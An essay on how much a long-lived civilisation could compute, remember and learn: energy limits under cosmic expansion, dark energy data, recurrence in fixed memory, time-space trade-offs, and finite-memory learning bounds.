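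A machine that erases 10¹⁸ bits a second would take more than 10⁹⁴ years to erase 10¹²⁰ bits. But a civilisation that doesn't collect matter from across the universe could erase fewer bits. If it converted fuel with the mass of the Earth entirely into energy, it could erase at most about 2 × 10⁹⁴ bits at the horizon's temperature.

Krauss and Starkman calculated their limit by assuming that processing a bit takes at least as much energy as erasing one. A reversible machine could exceed that limit, though it would still have to erase some bits to correct its errors. If it erased one bit for every 10¹⁵ operations, the limit would rise from about 10¹²⁰ operations to 10¹³⁵. The limit would disappear only if the number of erasures per operation kept falling towards zero, which is harder to achieve because some stored bits flip even while the machine is idle.

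### Saving energy for a colder universe

Even with a ceiling, a civilisation could get much more computation from its energy by using it later. The background will cool to the temperature of the horizon in about 1.4 trillion years, according to *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. A joule will then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. Ćirković and Radujkov estimate that the energy from fully converting a mass equal to the sun's could process about 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits at the present background temperature. The same energy could therefore process nearly 10¹⁰⁰ bits at the final temperature.

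Sandberg and colleagues suggest that this might explain why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have secured their resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder, which they call aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. Waiting increases the possible computation so much that the Earth's mass, used late, could power more than the whole observable universe used now. On this view, a civilisation with modest ambitions could stay at home and wait. It would gain little by starting early, because energy used before the universe is nearly at its coldest produces far fewer erasures.

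At the final temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it could make about 10¹¹⁵ erasures at this rate. They consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below this temperature most errors come from quantum tunnelling and further cooling doesn't prevent them. At that temperature, the civilisation would use about as much power as a large modern power station. It would make 10⁹³ erasures over 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, though protons may well have decayed long before the end of that period.

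Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the case for waiting rests on a mistake. They say the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasures and push the entropy into the cold body, until both reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends only on how far the two bodies' total entropy was below its maximum. The cosmic background doesn't affect that number, so the civilisation loses nothing by erasing now. Waiting seems better only if the civilisation has a store that can supply work but can't absorb entropy, so that all the entropy has to go into the background. But the present universe contains plenty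 of other places to put it.

Waiting does pay once everything the civilisation controls is at a single temperature. The only remaining source of work is then the difference between its store, at temperature R, and the background, at temperature T. For a store with heat capacity C, Bennett and colleagues find that the number of possible erasures is

(C / k ln 2) × (R/T − 1 − ln(R/T)).

When the background is at half the store's temperature, the second bracket is about 0.31. When the background is at a thousandth of the store's temperature, the bracket is about 992, roughly 3,200 times as large. A civilisation that uses every small temperature difference as soon as it appears gains almost nothing from the later cooling. The gain from each step is proportional to the square of the step's size, so splitting the same temperature drop into ten times as many steps reduces the total gain to about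 a tenth.

Even then, the civilisation could avoid waiting if it had spare matter. It could build an insulated container, trap some of the background radiation inside, and use this as a new place to put entropy. Only a civilisation that has used up all the matter it can reach must wait. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is another reason to acquire matter, even if that matter is completely inert. A civilisation that refuses to acquire more has only its own stock, so it would have to choose between waiting and wasting much earlier.

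Bennett and colleagues' criticism of the waiting argument seems right, though they admit that both models treat the background as an unlimited heat bath, an assumption that may not hold in a real expanding universe. If the background has a minimum temperature, a finite stock of matter allows only finitely many erasures in either model.

### Whether dark energy is constant

The minimum temperature and the ceiling both depend on the cause of the acceleration staying constant. Cosmologists call this unknown cause dark energy and describe it by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w equal to −1. Dark energy thins out as the universe expands if w is higher than −1, and becomes denser if w is lower.

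The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) tests this by mapping galaxies and other distant objects. Sound waves in the early universe left a typical distance between concentrations of matter, which astronomers use as a ruler to measure how the universe has expanded. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) compares a cosmological constant with a model in which w changes steadily as the universe grows. Combined with measurements of the microwave background, the DESI data favour a changing w at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant and the error estimates were right, a discrepancy this large would occur by chance about once in 500 experiments.

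Adding data on exploding stars can strengthen or weaken the result, depending on the catalogue. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) lists 2.8 sigma with the Pantheon+ catalogue, 3.8 with Union3 and 4.2 with the Dark Energy Survey's five-year sample. Physicists usually want 5 sigma to claim a discovery, and a result that varies this much between catalogues could partly reflect errors in them. Still, every combination of data in the DESI analysis points towards dark energy that is weakening today.

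Dark energy might not vanish even if it is weakening today. The data cover only the past, and DESI's model fits them with a formula chosen for convenience rather than derived from a theory of dark energy. Extending that formula into the future makes w rise without limit, which is not a credible prediction.

If dark energy weakens and then levels off, the universe would still have a minimum temperature, but a lower one. The horizon's temperature is proportional to the square root of the final energy density. If that density were a hundredth of today's, the minimum temperature would be a tenth as high and each joule could erase ten times as many bits, so the limit on computation would be higher but still finite.

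If dark energy fades to nothing, Dyson's plan might still work. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* considers quintessence, a hypothetical field whose energy density changes slowly with time. It finds that when this density is proportional to the field's value raised to the power −m, life can continue indefinitely if m is greater than 2. Dyson's total energy is finite only if the temperature can fall faster than t^(−1/3). While such a field changes slowly, the horizon's temperature falls as t^(−m/(m+4)), which is faster than t^(−1/3) exactly when m is greater than 2.

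The field might also decay completely and leave a universe whose expansion slows down again. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* discusses this possibility but still considers eternal survival very unlikely. In a large enough universe, random fluctuations might supply a few civilisations with free energy for longer than any given time, but ours would have almost no chance of being one of them.

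If w instead stays below −1, the acceleration would increase and the horizon's temperature would rise. Krauss and Starkman find a much lower limit in this case. Waiting would be a mistake because every erasure would take more energy later than now. Spreading processors across space and running them early would also outperform collecting the energy in one place, by a factor of up to 10¹⁰ when w is −1.2.

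## What a machine with fixed memory can do in unlimited time

A machine of fixed size must eventually run out of new states because its memory never gains bits. This is true even if dark energy fades, the universe keeps cooling and the machine gets enough energy to run forever. Long before it runs out of new states, it will run out of room for data its owners want to keep.

### Why a closed machine repeats itself

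A machine with N bits has 2^N possible states. After 2^N steps it has gone through 2^N + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so it must have been in at least one of them twice. If the machine receives no input from outside and its present state completely determines the next one, whatever followed the repeated state the first time must follow it again, so the machine repeats the same loop forever. This return to an earlier state is called recurrence.

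Three bits can represent the numbers 0 to 7. In the table below, one machine adds 1 at each step and another squares its number and then adds 1. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by 8.

| Step | Adding 1 | Squaring and adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 | 001 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 011 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 010 |
| 5 | 101 | 101 |
| 6 | 110 | 010 |
| 7 | 111 | 101 |
| 8 | 000 | 010 |

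The adding machine goes through all eight states before repeating one, which is the maximum for a three-bit machine. The squaring machine enters a loop of two states and never returns to 000, because 001 and 101 both lead to 010. A reversible machine can't merge states like this, so the first state it repeats is always its starting state, which holds no trace of anything it computed in between.

Most rules for updating N bits repeat a state sooner than adding 1 does. A rule chosen at random typically repeats after about 2^(N/2) steps, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

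A civilisation whose states recur can't keep improving forever, but it doesn't have to forget everything. It could lock most of its memory and let only the rest change, or it could reach its best state and stay there, which is a loop of length one.

### Random numbers and outside input

This problem is why Finney doubted that Bradbury could really live with finite memory. He argued in their 2002 exchange that endless life needs infinitely many states, which only infinite memory can provide. By memory he meant hardware that can take on different states, not recollections of the past. Someone who lived the same life over and over couldn't tell this from living it once, so Finney didn't see what the repeats would add.

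Another participant, Curt Adams, suggested adding a source of random numbers. This would have to be a physical process such as radioactive decay, because a program that generates random-looking numbers is part of the machine's state and repeats with it. With true randomness, the machine has no fixed loop. Finney accepted this, but pointed out that there are still only finitely many states, and slightly fewer than before, since the randomiser uses some of the hardware. The machine would jump among old states with no record of its path. Finney compared this to a resurrection in which people relive the days of their lives in random order, never aware that they have lived them before.

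Adams also objected that nobody has proved the universe is digital. But Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that a confined mechanical system will almost always return arbitrarily close to its starting condition, even if its motions are continuous. The theorem doesn't necessarily apply to an expanding system, and Dyson's analog memory relies on expansion.

A machine that takes in data from outside needn't loop either. Even a single bit of memory is enough to relay an endless, never-repeating signal from a telescope to a transmitter. But the machine can remember only a limited amount about its past. Aaronson (1998), in *Consciousness Is Finite (But I Don't Mind)*, describes an ordinary computer as a device with at most 2^N states, whose next state depends only on its current state and current input. If such a computer could have received any of 2^N + 1 different input histories, at least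 two of them must leave it in the same state, and it will then respond identically to later inputs whichever of the two occurred. A three-bit machine that counts passing ships by adding 1 for each can't distinguish eight ships from none.

### Whether repetition matters

Aaronson, a computer scientist, argues that finiteness is nothing to worry about. If a brain can receive any of A inputs and produce any of B outputs at each moment, and a life lasts at most T seconds with K moments in each, then there are at most (AB)^(KT) possible lives. That number is finite even when Aaronson sets both K and T to 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Immaterial souls wouldn't change this, since a soul could still make only that many different series of choices.

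Aaronson doesn't think this makes life or art trivial. A painter chooses one picture from a finite set, but the set is enormous and judging its members is extremely hard, so the choice can still be creative. In 2001 he added a note to the article saying he didn't know how much he agreed with it.

The argument also assumes a maximum lifespan, which an immortal doesn't have. An endless life has infinitely many possible histories even if it has only two states, because the states can follow one another in infinitely many orders. But an immortal has only finitely many possible states, so it will eventually run out of new ones, however many there are.

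Mike Perry, an advocate of life extension, says in *Deconstructing Deathism* (2013) that repeating a finite number of experiences forever isn't true immortality. According to Perry, an immortal must keep growing and permanently retain an ever-larger body of information, which requires a habitat that expands or is already infinite.

George Hart had argued that as memory grows, your first century would eventually make up such a tiny fraction of your memories that the person you are today would in effect be dead. Perry replies that an immortal could schedule time for remembering. Half of that time could go to the first century, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, so no century's share would shrink however many came later.

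Repetition may not be bad in itself. If someone completely forgets a wonderful holiday and then has an identical one, the second still seems worth having. A civilisation that cared mostly about good experiences might be content with a very long loop of them. But if it wanted to grow in learning and wisdom, the loop would be useless after the first pass, because at each point it would know exactly as much as it had on the pass before.

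The physicist Frank Tipler made growing memory part of his definition of eternal life. Tipler, in *The Physics of Immortality*, says that life continues forever only if it meets three conditions:

1. Information processing continues to the end of time along at least one path through spacetime.
2. The amount of information processed is infinite, counting only processing that can communicate its results to that path.
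3. The amount of information stored at any one time grows without limit as the end of time approaches.

Tipler included the storage requirement because a computer with finite memory could meet the other two and still repeat itself endlessly. He finds such a life morally repugnant or meaningless, and thinks it reasonable to say that the computer would exist for only a finite subjective time. *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986) makes a similar point that a true universal Turing machine can be built only in a universe that can both process and store infinitely many bits. Fixed digital hardware can at best meet Tipler's conditions on processing.

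Tipler concluded that only a closed universe, one that eventually collapses, could satisfy all three conditions. In a universe that just manages to keep expanding, a finite amount of energy is enough to process infinitely many bits, but distances grow so much that signalling across the civilisation would take unlimited energy. If the universe expands faster, structures large enough to store the growing information can't form. A collapsing universe could become much hotter in one direction than in others, and this temperature difference could supply more and more energy. Thinking could then speed up enough to fit infinitely many thoughts into the finite time left.

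Tipler treated a closed universe as a testable prediction, and the evidence so far counts against it. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating as unfortunate for the theory. There may be other sources of endless energy. *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* finds that civilisations could process infinite information by exploiting temperature differences created by gravitational tides, though not if the cosmological constant is positive. One can still accept Tipler's view that endless life needs endless storage while rejecting his cosmology.

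### How soon memory becomes a problem

Recurrence is a decisive objection only if time is infinite. *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far. A counter of 400 bits, or 50 bytes, has 2⁴⁰⁰ states, which is about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. It could give each of those operations a different number and have more than half its numbers left. It could also count up to Krauss and Starkman's upper limit on all future processing, which is 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Even a machine with a randomly chosen rule would need only about 800 bits to run that long without repeating a state.

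A civilisation with 10¹⁵ bits could therefore set aside 400 of them as a counter, and its machine would not repeat a state before it reached the ceiling. The counter would not add to what the civilisation knows, since the rest of the memory could still repeat itself. But it suggests that recurrence by itself is a weak objection to growing on fixed hardware. Aaronson warns against the "fallacy of the virtually infinite", treating an enormous number as if it were infinity. He is right that a 400-bit counter must overflow if it runs forever, but if physics limits the number of operations, the counter will stop before it overflows.

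The civilisation runs out of room for memories much sooner. Perry's schedule works for time because an immortal can keep dividing time into smaller portions, but a bit can't be divided. If the civilisation gave half of its 10¹⁵ bits to its first century, a quarter to its second and so on, the fiftieth century would get less than one bit.

Perry also describes a gentler schedule, one version of which gives the nth century a fraction 10/((n + 9)(n + 10)) of the total. After about 10 billion years, each new century would get less than one bit. No schedule could reserve even one bit per century for more than 10¹⁷ years, by which time the machine would have performed only about 3 × 10⁴² operations. The civilisation would have to compress its history or throw most of it away.

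### Trading time for memory

A machine that is short of memory can often make up for it by trying possibilities one at a time. Suppose it has a list of who is friends with whom among 100 people, and must find the largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else. There are 2¹⁰⁰ groups to check. The list takes 4,950 bits, and the machine also needs 100 bits for the group it is checking and another 100 for the best group so far, plus a little working space.

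At 10¹⁸ groups a second, the search would take about 40,000 years. With 120 people, the memory needed grows by less than half, but the time grows by a factor of a million, to 42 billion years. Cleverer methods exist, but Aaronson notes that nobody has found one that is efficient for every case, and most computer scientists assume there isn't one.

Time can replace memory much more generally than this example suggests. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) considers multitape Turing machines, which store data on several tapes and move along each of them one square at a time. He proves that if such a machine can answer a yes-or-no question in t steps, another can answer it with memory proportional to √(t log t). The best previous result for these machines, which had stood for 50 years, needed memory proportional to t/log t.

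His method cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. The result of each block depends on the results of a few earlier blocks, which depend on a few earlier ones, and so on back to the input. These dependencies form a tree about t/b levels high, with the final answer at the root and about b bits at each point where branches meet. The obvious way to work through the tree stores b bits for every level, or t bits in total, so it saves no memory.

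In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to reuse the same b bits at every level, adding only about log b bits per level. The total is then roughly b + (t/b) log b. Increasing b raises the first term and lowers the second, so the total is smallest when they are about equal, with b close to √(t log t).

If we ignore constant factors, 10¹⁵ bits are enough for any computation of about 10²⁸ steps, which would take over 300 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. With the earlier method, the same memory would be enough for only 6 × 10¹⁶ steps, which would take less than a tenth of a second. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) further reduces the free memory needed by borrowing memory already full of other data and restoring that data afterwards. This method could suit a civilisation whose memory is always full.

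Ordinary computers can access any memory address directly. Williams doesn't know how to extend his result to all such machines, but it does extend to those whose sequence of addresses is easy to work out in advance.

The more serious drawback is speed, because one part of the method takes time that grows exponentially with b. If constant factors are again ignored, 10¹²⁰ operations would be enough to reproduce a computation of only about 12,000 steps. The method would therefore not be a workable way to save memory if physics limits the number of operations to anywhere near 10¹²⁰, though it would work in unlimited time.

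Even unlimited time can't completely replace memory. The space hierarchy theorem, which Williams also uses, shows that when one memory limit grows faster with the size of the problem than another, some problems can be solved within the larger limit but not within the smaller one.

The proof constructs such a problem. Each input describes a machine that keeps to the smaller allowance, and the task is to give the opposite of the answer that machine gives when run on its own description. A machine with the larger allowance can do this by simulating the smaller machine and reversing its answer. It also counts the steps, and if the count exceeds the number of states the smaller machine can be in, the smaller machine must be in a loop and the larger one answers "no". No machine with the smaller allowance can solve the problem, because it would give the wrong answer on its own description. This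 is true however long the smaller machine runs, since the proof puts no limit on its running time.

The theorem is about how memory needs grow as problems get larger, not about any one computer. But for problems like this, a machine with fixed memory can't handle some problem sizes, however long it runs. Waiting eventually stops helping with every other problem too, because a closed machine with N bits that hasn't finished within 2^N steps is in a loop and will never finish.

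How much a civilisation gains from waiting for long computations depends partly on an unsolved question in mathematics. Williams shows that some problems solvable with an amount of memory s take almost s² steps on a multitape machine. Computer scientists widely believe that some take far longer than any fixed power of s, but nobody has proved it. The unsolved question is whether P, the problems solvable in time that grows as some power of their size, is the same as PSPACE, the problems solvable in memory that grows in this way. If they are the same, very long computations in small memories might be mostly unnecessary for anyone with moderately more memory.

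### Keeping the result of a long computation

After the 40,000-year search, the machine can erase its workings and keep only the 100 bits that record the winning group. The answers to a million such puzzles, in which a simple formula determines who is friends with whom, would fit in 12.5 megabytes. A list of coin tosses could fill that space in an instant, but finding the answers by brute force would take the machine 40 billion years.

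Bennett's logical depth captures this difference. A short program can describe the list of answers, since it need only state the formula and the search method, but it takes an extremely long time to run. The list is therefore probably deep, though proving this would mean showing that no similarly short program is much faster. The definition allows for programs slightly longer than the shortest because a few extra bits can sometimes save a great deal of time. Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", which says that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. If the list is deep, then some of what a civilisation might want to own can only come from long computation, and extra hardware helps only by making that computation faster.

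This is probably the best reason to think that a civilisation could go on gaining from a memory of fixed size, by replacing shallow contents with deeper ones. A closed machine with N bits that starts from a short program can't reach a depth much greater than 2^N steps before it repeats. For any memory of more than a few hundred bits, though, a physical limit of around 10¹²⁰ operations would come first.

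The machine still has to erase something to store deeper contents. If it erases an answer that it worked out for itself, it can keep the short program and work out the answer again, given enough time. It can't use this method to recover a record of how a civilisation began. Dyson cared more about losing such records than about repetition. Immortality hardly seemed worthwhile to him if people had to erase all trace of their origins to make room for new experience.

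### A memory that grows as the universe expands

Dyson proposed using analog memory, such as the angle between two stars, to get around the limits of fixed memory. If the precision with which an observer can measure the angle improves in proportion to the age of the universe, the measurement gains one decimal digit, or 3.3 bits, each time the universe becomes ten times older. One angle would gain 33 bits as the universe aged from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ years, and the next 33 bits would take until 10³⁰ years. Dyson suggested that a civilisation could also store information in the frequencies and energy levels of atoms, which an observer could in principle measure with precision that improves at the same rate.

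This growth has no limit, so it would meet Tipler's condition on storage without any new matter, but it is very slow. In Dyson's example of hibernation, subjective time grows as the fourth root of the universe's age. By the time people had ten times as much experience to remember, each angle would have gained only 13 bits. Dyson accepted that this would severely restrict how fast they could acquire permanent new knowledge, but thought it better than having no room at all.

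The scheme fails if the expansion of the universe accelerates. According to *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, a cosmological constant would stretch the light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies by a further factor of about 5,000 every 150 billion years. In a little over two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from those objects would have wavelengths greater than the width of the horizon, so nobody could read a memory stored in their positions. Gravity would keep nearer stars from receding from one another, so the expansion wouldn't add digits to their angles. *Universal Limits on Computation* argues that acceleration also limits how much information any civilisation can store. Dyson's dust cloud doesn't need distant stars, but it would also stop gaining memory once the cooling stopped.

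Without acceleration, the later digits would still be hard to keep accurate. A digital memory can tolerate small disturbances because there are gaps between its permitted values, but an angle can take any value, so each extra digit makes it ten times as sensitive. Dyson estimates that a star in a large galaxy passes close to another about once in 10¹⁹ years, and he notes that distant encounters change the stars' motions sooner. To read more digits, observers would also need wider telescopes, which they could build from fixed hardware only by spreading the parts further apart.

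## How much a learner with fixed memory can learn

A civilisation whose memory is full has to discard observations, but it can often keep what it learned from them. A nightly record of Mars's position in the sky over a thousand years would have about 365,000 entries. Six numbers describing the planet's orbit, together with the law of gravity, take up a few hundred bits and reproduce most of that record. A better theory need not take up more memory than the one it replaces. Kepler's ellipses predicted the positions of the planets much better than older systems of circles and took no more space to write down.

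A learner might keep compressing facts into theories, and replacing poor theories with better ones, long after its memory has no room for more facts. A civilisation that hoped to learn forever on fixed hardware would have to rely on these two processes. For some simple kinds of learning, mathematicians have worked out how much a learner with fixed memory can learn from endless evidence.

### Telling two coins apart

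Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. A learner with unlimited memory can count heads and tails and guess the bias from the majority. After 1,001 tosses, that guess will be wrong less than once in a billion trials. The risk keeps falling towards zero with more tosses, but storing the count takes more and more memory.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, asked how well a learner can do if it has only m states. After each toss it moves to a state that depends only on its previous state and the result, and each state stands for a guess about the coin. They found a floor below which no such learner can push its long-run rate of error, however many tosses it sees. When both answers are equally likely at the start, the floor is

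1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

Here γ measures how informative a single observation can be. Heads is 1.5 times as likely with one coin as with the other, and tails is two-thirds as likely. Dividing 1.5 by two-thirds gives a γ of 2.25, so the floor for this coin is 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)).

An obvious design is a counter, a row of states in which the learner moves up one after heads and down one after tails, staying put when a toss would take it past either end. It guesses according to which half of the row it is in. Hellman and Cover improved on this by making the end states hard to leave. When a toss would move the learner inward from an end, it moves only with some small probability, such as one in a thousand. It therefore spends nearly all its time at the ends, where its guesses are most reliable.

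| States | Bits | Error of the simple counter | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 31% | 23% |
| 8 | 3 | 16% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 4 | 3.8% | 0.23% |
| 32 | 5 | 0.15% | 0.00035% |

Making the end states harder to leave brings the error closer to the floor, but the learner then takes longer to leave the wrong one. A learner with more time can therefore get closer to the floor, but only more memory lowers the floor itself. In general, no learner reaches it.

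This result assumes that the tosses are independent and that the learner always follows the same rule. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, explain that if the rule can change with time, three states are enough to make the error arbitrarily small. An earlier scheme of Cover's used four. In Cover's scheme, the learner looks alternately for unbroken runs of heads and of tails, changes its guess only after finding a complete run, and slowly lengthens the runs it looks for. Eventually only the side the coin favours still produces runs that long. But the learner needs a clock that counts without limit to track how long the current run should be, and that clock is extra memory outside the learner.

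The sticky ends need a source of random numbers. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that a learner can replace that source with extra bits of memory, and that the number of extra bits depends on the problem but not on the size of the memory. The hypotheses also don't need to be as precise as "60 per cent". *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) lets each hypothesis cover a set of possible distributions and still calculates the lowest achievable error to within one state.

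The error floor hardly matters for a learner with a large memory. Six bits are enough to bring the error on this coin below one in a hundred billion, and a machine with 10¹⁵ bits could store six for each of 160 trillion such coins. Finer distinctions need more memory. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) restates Hellman and Cover's result as a minimum number of states, which is inversely proportional to the difference between the two coins' probabilities of heads, so halving the difference takes about one more bit. If the coins land heads 50.1 and 49.9 per cent of the time, a learner with 16 states is wrong at least 48.5 per cent of the time, and it needs about 1,150 states, or 11 bits, to reduce the error to 1 per cent. A civilisation with fixed memory could be almost certain about any one question like this, but it couldn't keep adding questions or making them finer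 indefinitely.

### Finding an answer can take more memory than keeping it

The coin learner starts with a list of two possible answers. In a problem called parity learning, the answer is a hidden string of n bits, and the learner has to work it out from clues. Each clue is a random string of the same length, plus one bit that is 1 if the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. If the hidden string is 101, the learner might see these clues:

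| Random string | Places where both have a 1 | Extra bit |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 0 |

A learner that keeps all three can solve them like simultaneous equations. The strings 110 and 111 differ only in the last place, and their extra bits differ, so the last hidden bit must be 1. Given that, the clue 011 means the middle bit is 0, and then 110 means the first bit is 1.

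This method is Gaussian elimination, and it needs only slightly more than n clues. But the learner may have to hold n clues of n bits each, so the memory it needs grows with the square of n. If the learner simplifies the equations as they arrive, it needs to keep only about k × (n − k) bits after k useful clues, which is at most n²/4.

A learner can use far less memory by holding one guess at a time and testing it against new clues. A wrong guess fails each test with probability one-half, so the learner can usually reject it after a clue or two. This takes only slightly more than n bits of memory, but the learner may have to try all 2^n possible guesses, which is eight for three bits and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

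| n (bits in the answer) | Memory for elimination (about n²/4) | n²/25 | Possible guesses (2^n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 400 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 40,000 | 10³⁰¹ |

There is no method in between that needs only modest memory and a modest number of clues. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of clues that grows exponentially with n. More exactly, suppose the learner has at most cn² bits, with c below 1/20, and sees at most 2^(αn) clues, with α below (5/3)(1/20 − c). Then its chance of finding the hidden string is at most about 2^(−αn). When c is 1/25, α can be almost 1/60. The theorem places no useful limit on small problems, because n²/25 is less than n when n is below 25.

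The proof treats each memory state as a set of equations that the learner knows to be true. Random clues lead to any particular set with a probability of only about 2^(−n²), apart from a constant in the exponent. A learner therefore needs roughly 2^(n²) states to have much chance of reaching a useful one, and this takes about n² bits. The hard part for Raz was showing that learners of this kind can approximate every possible learner, including those that don't store equations.

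The example machine with 10¹⁵ bits could use elimination to find hidden strings of up to about 63 million bits. For strings longer than about 158 million bits, its memory is below Raz's threshold, and it would need something like 2 to the power 2.6 million clues. Physics may allow only about 2⁴⁰⁰ operations, so the machine has no realistic chance of finding such a string, even though its memory could hold six million strings of 158 million bits. A machine with seven times as much memory could find a string of that length from little more than 158 million clues.

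This shows that a patient learner can't always make up for a small memory, though parity is an unusual problem. A guess with a single wrong bit predicts no better than a coin toss, so a learner gets no sign that it is close. Scientific theories can often be slightly wrong and still predict well, as Newton's laws do for most things. But Berg and colleagues report that Raz later found the same abrupt change in a large class of learning problems.

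Raz also assumes that the learner can return to a clue only if it has stored it. But some data remains available without the learner storing it, as when astronomers look at the same star again. Looking again may help, but the benefit is limited. Garg, Raz and Tal's *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) shows that if a learner goes through the same clues twice and its memory grows more slowly than n^1.5, the number of clues it needs still grows at least exponentially with the square root of n.

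### What a theory of limited length can prove

A civilisation could go on deriving theorems from the same few axioms forever, but the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a limit to what it could prove. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a theory is the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems. Chaitin showed that a theory with a complexity of N bits can't prove that any particular string has a complexity much greater than N.

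To see why, suppose someone used the theory to prove that a certain string has a complexity greater than k. A program could go through the theorems one by one until it found a statement of that form, then print the string it describes. The program needs N bits for the theory, a few more to write down k, and a fixed number for the search instructions. If k is larger than this total, the program prints the string using fewer than k bits, so the theorem is false.

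*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of standard set theory. If the theory had a complexity of 5,000 bits, almost all strings 6,000 bits long would be more complex than that, but no one could use the theory to prove this for any of them. Chaitin calculated the fixed allowance exactly for a programming language of his own, getting 1,127 bits in one version of *The Limits of Mathematics* and 735 in a later version. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports an objection by the philosopher Raatikainen that this allowance depends heavily on the choice of programming language, so Chaitin was wrong to read so much into the theory's own complexity.

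A sealed machine with N bits is a program of about N bits, so the limit applies to everything it will ever prove, provided it proves only true things. But this hardly matters for statements about complexity, because a string with a complexity well above N would be too long for the machine to hold.

These unprovable facts are also probably not what anyone means by wisdom. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives the example of a random string whose complexity is almost certainly above 100,000, though nobody could prove it in set theory. Anyone who watched the coin tosses that produced the string can be practically certain of this without a proof. It would be odd to call a civilisation unwise because it couldn't prove that its coin tosses had no pattern.

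A better example is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually halts. A theory of N bits can determine at most about N of Ω's binary digits. With enough of these digits, one could in principle work out whether any short program halts. One such program looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, so knowing whether it halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742. So at least some of what can't be proved from a fixed set of axioms would interest mathematicians. To prove more, they would have to adopt new axioms, and they couldn't work out which to choose by deduction from the old ones.

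### When the world is bigger than the learner

The hidden string and the coin stay the same while the learner studies them. A civilisation would also want to know about things that change, and there may be far more of them than it can remember. The machine learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call this the big world hypothesis. Their claim is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore can't represent the best way to behave (Amii, 2023).

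A learner that is part of the world can't escape this limit by growing. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that the learner's complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the learner itself, which would take up the whole learner. More computing power also lets a learner observe the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, that AI models are converging on a shared description of reality. If that description were short enough, a learner with fixed memory might eventually learn all of it. The laws of physics seem to be short, but knowing the law of gravity doesn't tell anyone where every asteroid is. Each hypothesis could therefore be right about a different kind of knowledge.

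In a big world, as Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, put it, an agent must "ingest, retain, and eject the right information". Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, calculate what the right information is in a simple case. Their agent tries to estimate a quantity that drifts at random, such as the position of a buoy, from noisy measurements. It knows the rules by which the quantity drifts, but it can retain only B bits of information about everything it has measured, on average. If it tracks one quantity, its mean squared error is

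noise error + λ × 4^(−B).

Even an agent with unlimited memory would have the noise error, and λ is the variance of that agent's best estimate. Each extra bit divides the error due to limited memory by four, so five bits remove more than 99.9 per cent of it. Taking more measurements does not reduce this error in the long run.

An agent that tracks several independent quantities sometimes does best by remembering nothing about some of them. Suppose it has two bits of memory for two quantities, one with a λ of 16 and the other with a λ of 1. It should use both bits on the first, which reduces that part of the error from 16 to 1. The second quantity becomes worth remembering only after that, and the agent should split a third bit equally between the two.

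Old observations also become less useful for prediction. If a quantity keeps nine-tenths of its value at each step and the rest of its movement is random, its correlation with its value 50 steps earlier is only about 0.005. An agent that stored those old values would have less room for recent ones, which predict much better. Forgetting can therefore improve its predictions even if the rules governing the world never change.

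Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, try to define the ability to keep adapting. They imagine an agent as a small pattern inside a much larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of an infinite grid on and off. The agent's "interactivity" is the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once we know its past behaviour. A high score requires complicated behaviour that builds on experience. An agent scores close to zero if it always does the same thing, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help to predict what it will do.

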